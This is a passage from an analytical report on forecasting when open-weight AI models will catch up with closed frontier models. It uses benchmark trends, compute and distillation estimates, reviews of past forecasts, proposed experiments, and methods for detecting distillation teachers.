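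| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 37% | 64% |

K3.1 Pro beats every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a command-line terminal, with a score of 67%. Open models could therefore reach Astra's level in some kinds of agentic work long before they reach it in science.

On the previous version of the index, the best open model was three points behind the leader, so it was at most three points behind Astra. The new tests widened its gap to Astra to 11 points, though the models hadn't changed. A forecaster using the old version could reasonably have expected a match by the end of 2026. The new version better supports the June date, which comes from the longer lag on private benchmarks.

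### Extending the trends until they cross

To extend the trends, a forecaster fits one line to the record scores of open models and another to those of closed models. Open models would match Astra when their line reaches Astra's score, and they would match the best closed model of the day when the two lines meet.

scaling01's lines, which compare Chinese with American models, give a date for Astra's level after a correction for the shift in the index. K3 gained about 2.5 points between July and October, so Astra's 167 corresponds to roughly 164.5 on scaling01's older scale. scaling01 expects Moonshot's line to reach 161 on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai's to reach it on 31 December. Gaining another 3.5 points would take both until late March 2027. The combined line for all Chinese models reaches 161 later, on 7 March, so at about 15 points a year it would reach Astra's level at the end of May.

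These dates have wide margins of error. For the combined line, scaling01 gives a 90% interval of 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 for reaching 161, which treats the target score as certain. scaling01's interval for Mythos Preview's score runs from 158 to 166, and eight points correspond to more than six months of progress. Astra's score must have some error too.

The date when open models catch up is far less certain. If the gap is nine points and closed models gain 14 points a year, open models improving at Z.ai's rate of 16.2 points a year would catch up in about four years, in autumn 2030. At 15 points a year they would need nine years, and at Moonshot's rate of 13.8 they would never catch up. scaling01 also expects them not to catch up on the ECI, partly because Anthropic has been improving faster than any Chinese company. Its models have gained 18 points a year, even excluding Mythos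 Preview.

On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's lines for the two countries cross in late 2027, and Moonshot's line passes Anthropic's as early as February. scaling01 trusts this result less because agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese developers are strong, made up 58% of the index. The index's 100-point limit can also make the leader appear to slow down as it nears the top, but after scaling01 corrected for this, Moonshot and Z.ai still had higher peak rates of progress. Artificial Analysis has since replaced several of the tests, so nobody can check the forecast against the version of the index it was based on.

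Task length gives a different crossing date. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human would need. From METR's data, Mozilla finds that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Closed models can currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The number of months until the lines meet is

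log₂(1.74) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11.

Open models would catch up in the summer of 2027, 11 months after September 2026. But scaling01 puts the doubling time for AI models at about four months, a month and a half shorter than the figure used here for closed models. If closed models doubled that quickly, the gap would hardly narrow, and open models would take more than ten years to catch up.

Both lines can also change slope. Epoch AI finds that progress at the frontier sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. If the frontier has since gained 14 or 15 points a year, it was gaining about 7.5 before. A forecaster could not have predicted the change from the scores up to April 2024, and extending the earlier trend would have put the frontier about 14 points too low two years later, which is more than the gap between K3 and Astra.

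### Compute, distillation and release policy

The third method tries to explain the lag before predicting it. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese developers would be about 13 months behind American ones on computing power alone, and that distillation recovers about half of this. Let a be the share of that benefit that remains after closed developers protect their models. The lag in months is then

13 − 6.5a.

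| Benefit of distillation that remains | Lag | Date for Astra's level |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6.5 months | mid-March 2027 |
| Half | 9.75 months | late June 2027 |
| None | 13 months | early October 2027 |

These dates apply to Chinese models, whether or not their developers publish the weights. The last row is probably too pessimistic for Astra, because developers had collected a lot of text before the safeguards of autumn 2026. Those safeguards should affect models that begin training in 2027 more than models that are nearly finished.

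The forecaster can change compute in the same way. The 13-month figure is based on a sixteenfold American advantage in compute, and effective compute at the frontier grows about thirteenfold a year on these estimates. If chip controls doubled the advantage, every date in the table would be about three months later. The two simpler methods cannot include such a change until it affects the scores.

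The last step is to estimate when, if ever, a developer that reaches the target will publish the weights. Suppose three developers reach Astra's level in March, May and July 2027, and each has a 70% chance of releasing its model openly. The chance of an open model at that level is 70% in March, 91% by May and 97% by July. The forecast is fairly reliable if several developers reach the target at around the same time and decide independently whether to publish. It is much less reliable if one company is far ahead of the other open developers, or if a government stops all of them from publishing.

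A forecast of when a Chinese company will match the frontier could come true well before the same forecast for open weights, because the best Chinese models are not always open. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight major releases from November, all closed, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. In the last week of November, Qwen4-Max was the best Chinese model for web development on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). It was 70 rating points behind the leader, while the next Chinese model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 139 behind. By the usual rating formula, voters would prefer the leader to Qwen4-Max about 60% of the time and to K3.1 Pro about 69% of the time.

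Forecasters also have to decide whether to count a model as open when its developer has only promised to publish the weights. When Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index, it listed K3.1 Pro as an open model eight days before Moonshot published the weights. The gap between the best open model and the leader was 12 points with K3.1 Pro included, and 26 points among models whose weights were already available to download.

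The component method relies on uncertain inputs. As the section on distillation's share explained, the figures of 13 and 6.5 months make no allowance for copied methods or hired staff. The calculation also assumes that the benefits add up, although a developer short of compute might gain more from distillation than one with plenty.

To forecast when open models will match the moving frontier, the method also needs the speed of research inside closed companies. Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps by as much as 3. If the frontier's pace rose from 14 to 27 points a year and open models stayed at 14, the gap would grow by about 13 points a year. But faster research might not raise scores by the same factor, because training runs still need compute. Open developers can also use AI in their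 research. The date for matching Astra's level depends much less on research speed inside closed companies, because Astra's score is already fixed.

### Doubleword's forecast for 3 December 2026

Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, published a forecast that open models would match closed ones around 3 December 2026. Around June 2026, he calculated the backward-looking lag of the best open model in each month on the Artificial Analysis index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and he fitted a straight line to it to find when it would reach zero.

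If the lag shrinks in a straight line, open models are improving at a constant multiple of the closed models' pace. For example, if the lag falls from 12 months to zero in two years, open models cover 36 months of closed progress in 24 months, or one and a half times the pace. A forecaster who extends the line must assume that open models can keep this up even as they run out of better models to learn from.

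Dborin himself doubted the result. He repeated the analysis on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. Much of the apparent catch-up came from the coding index, whose lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. Most of the other lags had grown moderately. Adding the five-month average to Astra's release date gives late January or early February 2027.

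The forecast did not come true. Raschka published his comparison on 3 December, the predicted date, when Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that closed models had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon had released the weights of Ergo two days before the predicted date, but Ergo scored 323, which put it 177 days behind closed models.

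Other rankings from the same weeks also put closed models ahead. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is 19 points more than K3.1 Pro scored in October. ITHome reports that the open-weight Kimi K3 ranked first among Chinese models but only 22nd among all models in Arena's overall ranking for 23 to 29 November. Every model in the top ten was closed. Kimi K3 had 1,488 points and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527, which implies that voters would choose Gemini's answer over Kimi's about 56% of the time. Ordinary users might therefore notice little difference between the two.

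Dborin's line missed by less on the tests it was based on. Before Artificial Analysis changed its index in October, the best open model was within three points of the leader. The harder tests then widened the gap, and closed models released in November raised the score that open models had to match. The forecast relied on one index, and it seems to have failed both because Dborin misjudged the models and because the index changed. Dborin's own average across 18 measures would have been a better guide.

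### SemiAnalysis's halving rule

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. It concluded that the time halves with each era. For the first era, the figure below counts from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Catch-up time |
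|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | about 16.7 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Three eras give only two ratios, and the second depends on the choice of starting model. The catch-up time fell by 44% if the agentic era began with Opus 4.5, but by only 29% if it began with GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis prefers Opus 4.5 as the starting point because experts found it more reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests.

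The figure for the reasoning era also depends on the tests. SemiAnalysis found that the original R1 was still 12 points short of the target, so it counted the version that DeepSeek released four months later. But on the Progress Index, Raschka measures a lag of 130 days (4.3 months) for the original R1, which is the time between o1-preview's release and R1's. If the figure were 4.3 months instead of 8.5, the catch-up time would have fallen sharply once and then stopped falling.

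If the halving continued, open models would match the first closed model of the next era in about 2.4 months, and the first of the era after that in about 1.2 months. The lag would never reach zero, so the rule gives no date for catching up with the frontier. It gives a date for Astra only if Astra opened a new era. In that case, an open model should have matched Astra by mid-November 2026, or by early December if the halving starts from GLM-5.2's six months. K3.1 Pro came out in time but scored 11 points below Astra on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index.

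SemiAnalysis chose each era's tests partly by taste and popularity, and a forecaster cannot know in advance when an era will begin or which tests will define it. Its composite scores also seem to overrate open models. SemiAnalysis says that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on them, but that its own staff still prefer Fable for daily work. K3 was five points behind Fable on the ECI.

Closed developers also released models more often in each successive era. SemiAnalysis puts the average time between releases at 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. In the time open models took to catch up, closed developers therefore made about 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 to 3.6 in the third. More frequent releases may each bring a smaller improvement, so the count is only a rough measure of progress. But open models may have caught up in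 fewer months mainly because the whole industry sped up, in which case they have gained little on the newest closed model.

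## What data would make these forecasts reliable?

The most valuable missing evidence is a controlled experiment that trains the same student model with and without a teacher, using equal computation. The next most valuable data are records of what open developers trained on, results from private tests under matching conditions, and the dates on which companies finished their models. Without such data, forecasters have to infer the effect of distillation from the lag between closed and open models, and very different causes can produce the same steady lag.

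### Training with and without a teacher

*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing study. It compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning (RL), using Qwen3 students with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and teachers with up to 32 billion. For every token the student writes in RL, Liu, Li and colleagues count 10 operations per student parameter: 2 to write the token, 2 to recompute its probability and 6 to update the model. Distillation adds 2 per teacher parameter, because the teacher has to process every token too. RL on a 4B student takes about 40 billion operations per token, while distillation from a 32B teacher takes about 104 billion.

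Distillation from an ordinary outside teacher usually did worse than RL. On programming problems, the 4B student reached 46.4% through RL but peaked at 28.7% with the 32B teacher, after more than a hundred times as much computation. RL also did better on mathematics problems that the untrained student never solved and a teacher usually did, where a teacher should help most. The most efficient teacher was a copy of the student that had already been trained with RL, but using it requires running that RL first.

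In DeepSeek's comparison, a 32B model distilled from R1 beat the same base model trained by RL alone. This may not conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, because DeepSeek's student imitated written solutions from a much larger teacher, while theirs learned from their teachers' output probabilities, which closed models don't provide. Neither study measures how much a closed model's text helps a large student that is also trained with a lot of RL.

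*Residual Advantage* (2026) combines RL with guidance from an 8B teacher. RL alone raised two small students' average mathematics scores by 12 to 15 points, and the teacher added another 1.7 to 5.0. This fits the view that RL produces most of the gain, but results from students this small are weak evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Evidence on whether stronger teachers produce better students is also mixed. Liu and colleagues found that larger RL-trained teachers did not. In *ForkLeft* (2026), every increase in teacher strength produced a larger gain, and an 8B student's average gain rose from 1.5 to 3.2 points. Its students were diffusion language models, which fill in text in a flexible order instead of writing from left to right, so the result may not apply to ordinary language models.

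### A possible experiment

A better experiment would use three successive generations of one closed model as teachers and students of three sizes, such as 8B, 32B and several hundred billion parameters. Researchers would prepare each student in one of four ways, then use the rest of its computing budget for RL on the same problems.

| Group | Preparation before RL | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| RL only | None | None |
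| Own answers | Fine-tuning on the student's own correct answers | None |
| Visible text | Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, summaries and tool use | Three generations |
| Full reasoning | The same, plus the teacher's hidden reasoning | Three generations |

That makes eight versions of each student, or 24 in total, and training each version three times would take 72 runs. Comparing "own answers" with "visible text" would separate the value of a stronger teacher from the value of fine-tuning before RL. Comparing "visible text" with "full reasoning" would show how much developers lose when a company hides its model's reasoning.

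The researchers should measure mathematics, programming, factual recall and long agent tasks separately, on private tests. They should also let the groups without a teacher train well past the common budget, to see how much extra computation would replace the teacher. If S₀(C) is the score without a teacher after computation C, and S₁(C) the score with one, the compute multiplier k is the number for which

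S₀(kC) = S₁(C).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of computation adds 5 points to a model's score without a teacher. A teacher that adds 8 points then has the same effect as multiplying computation by a factor k of 2^(8/5), or about 3. For a teacher that adds 3 points, k is about 1.5. If k grew with each generation of teachers, that would be evidence that distillation makes open models improve faster as well as raising their scores.

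The accounts should list the cost of the teacher's answers separately, because an outside developer pays for them by the token and pays nothing directly towards training the teacher. This work needs no new technology, but training the largest students would be expensive. A research institute such as Ai2, which published the whole pipeline for Olmo 3, could train the smaller ones. Only the company that owns the closed teacher could supply its hidden reasoning.

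Terms of service are a further obstacle. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says that people largely accept distillation by outside researchers who are not building a commercial competitor. That acceptance might not extend to an open developer that wanted to release its student model.

### Training data and compute

The experiment would show how much a given amount of teacher text helps, but forecasters would also need to know how much teacher text open developers use. Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear from public information how important distillation is for Chinese developers. She thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow American companies so quickly.

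Some developers already disclose a lot about the models and data behind their releases. For *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), Adhikesaven, Sun and Min built a system that searches papers, code and dataset descriptions for this information. It found 1,060 verified links behind four open releases, including Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. In a wider count, 75–82% of each release's links led to other organisations.

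Some chains are long enough that developers don't know about them. According to the main paper on DR Tulu, a research model from Ai2, OpenAI models generated the model's training data. The paper's appendix mentions data from another Ai2 tool, and that tool's code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. But the system can find only what developers have declared somewhere, and a count of links doesn't show how many tokens each teacher supplied. A more useful disclosure would list the number of tokens in each training stage and the share that each outside model generated.

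Developers should also report compute for pretraining and RL separately. Suppose a teacher cuts the RL compute needed to reach a given capability level by two-thirds, and RL would otherwise take half of all training compute. Total compute then falls by only a third, so the overall multiplier is 1.5 instead of 3. If effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, a multiplier of 1.5 is worth about two months and a multiplier of 3 about five. Epoch AI says there is too little data on companies' total compute budgets and calls the evidence on savings from distillation patchy.

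Companies may refuse to publish this information because rivals could use it. Toner distinguishes disclosure to the public, to a government and to an independent auditor. An auditor could inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the totals, and those would be enough for most forecasts.

### Inferring the teacher from the student's words

When developers disclose nothing, researchers can look for traces of a teacher in a model's outputs. This is called fingerprinting. The simplest fingerprints come from one-word answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, repeatedly asked 165 models for such things as a random number, a colour or an animal, in four languages. He compared the frequencies of their answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

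JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M),

where P and Q are two models' answer frequencies and M is their average. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 when the models never give the same answer. If one model says "blue" 80% of the time and "green" 20%, and another does the reverse, the divergence is 0.28. Averaged over all the questions, this measure matched a model to its documented family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

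Identifying the exact model works better. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used 40 one-word answers to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. It also found that Palmyra X5, sold by the American company Writer, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match, though Parikh warns that this doesn't prove one came from the other.

Identifying the teacher a model was distilled from is harder than recognising the model itself. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small student models on text from five possible teachers. Simply comparing how similar the texts were was barely better than chance for identifying the right teacher. Comparing sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, verb, identified it in roughly 50% to 70% of cases, against 20% for guessing.

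Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, do much better by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher they compute

ℓ_R − ℓ_S,

where ℓ_R is the earlier version's average loss per token on the teacher's text and ℓ_S is the student's. Suppose the loss falls from 1.2 to 0.9 on text from teacher A, and from 0.8 to 0.7 on text from teacher B. The scores are 0.3 and 0.1, so A is the likelier teacher, even though B's text is still easier for the student to predict.

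This method identified the right teacher for all 19 students in the controlled tests and for seven public models trained on R1's outputs. But it failed completely on the public models when the researchers used R1's final answers without its reasoning. Closed companies usually hide that reasoning, so the method is weakest for closed models, the teachers that matter most to these forecasts.

Rawat and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 itself. Among the possible teachers, o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The researchers call this result preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling o1.

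### Contact is not gain

Even a perfect fingerprint would not show how much a student learned. In one test, Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after only 32 training examples. They matched all 19 of their students to a teacher, but the students' gains on the mathematics test MATH-500 ranged from 1.4 to 13.6 points.

Similar outputs can also come from similar data. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that models ranked as most likely in response to 250 knowledge questions. The average overlap was 0.48 for models trained independently on identical data, 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base, and 0.22 for models with no documented relationship. A model can also come to resemble another by training on text from the web, even if its developer never queried the other model.

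The same problem affects models' answers about their origins. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four named Anthropic and four named DeepSeek, with some naming more than one. Models from the American companies Arcee and Prime Intellect were among those that named DeepSeek. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. Such answers may result from deliberate distillation, text from the web or a plain mistake.

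Borrowing also goes both ways. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. In Adhikesaven and colleagues' records, Alibaba's Qwen models contributed directly to 167 later models and datasets, and OpenAI's GPT-4 to 65. Developers may be more willing to disclose using an open model than a closed one whose terms forbid such use, so these counts don't show which contributed more overall.

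### Private tests under the same conditions

Better tests would help forecasters choose between the shorter lag on public benchmarks and the longer one on private benchmarks. Government institutes and independent testers hold most of the private benchmarks, but their tasks, tools and token limits differ.

A small test by a security researcher shows why equal conditions matter. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, gave models ten hacking tasks based on unpublished flaws his group had found, under the same limits of 5 million and 25 million tokens. The open-weight GLM 5.1 outperformed the closed Claude Opus 4.6, its alleged teacher, but lost to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The test covers one field, and each task makes up a tenth of the average score, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a distilled model is always worse than its teacher.

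Testers also need to know which model they are testing. Parikh checked 96 hosted versions of 13 open models, and four did not match the model they were sold as. One sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was Google's Gemma 4. Settings also varied. Of 15 hosted versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before nearly every answer and three never did. A tester who used one of those three could underestimate the model's ability. Testers can avoid these problems by running the weights on their own computers, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

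### Completion dates and release dates

A lag between releases mixes the time needed to develop a model with the time companies wait before publishing it. The lag between completion dates is

release lag + closed developer's wait − open developer's wait.

If an open model comes out four months after a closed one, but the closed developer held its finished model for three months before release and the open developer held its own for one, the development lag is six months. A forecaster who saw only the release dates would underestimate that lag by two months.

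Only the developers know all of these dates. Outsiders have scattered clues, such as the fact that Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its launch. Toner wants companies to disclose how they use AI, including unreleased models, to speed up their own research. Those disclosures could also include when each model finished training and how it scored at that time, since companies often keep improving a model before release.

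### Writing and scoring a forecast

Even without better data, forecasters can make predictions that others can check. A good question names the measure, the score to reach, the test settings, the meaning of "open" and the deadline. For example:

> Will an open-weight model score at least as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 30 June 2027? Both scores must come from the first index table that Epoch AI publishes after 31 July 2027. Each model's score is its highest central estimate across the reasoning settings in that table. A model is open-weight if anyone could download its complete weights by 30 June 2027 without individual approval, whatever its licence says about commercial use. If Epoch AI publishes no such table by 31 December 2027, the question is void.

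Using one table prevents a change of scale from deciding the result, and using central estimates means a statistical tie doesn't count as a match. The extra month gives Epoch AI time to test models released just before the deadline. The last rule matters because an index can change or disappear. For example, Artificial Analysis replaced its tests before the date in Dborin's forecast.

The forecaster then gives a probability p. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is

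(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the forecaster says 70%. If an open model reaches Astra's score in time, the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If none does, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Under this rule, where lower scores are better, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead would give a worse expected score of 0.25.

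One result can't show whether a method works, because a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten. Forecasters could ask the same question with a deadline every three months, and add questions about private tests and about the best closed model at the time. Forecasts on related questions tend to be right or wrong together, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent ones. Forecasters who use a constant lag, trend lines or estimates of compute should all answer the same questions before the first deadline, so that nobody can choose a method after seeing the results.
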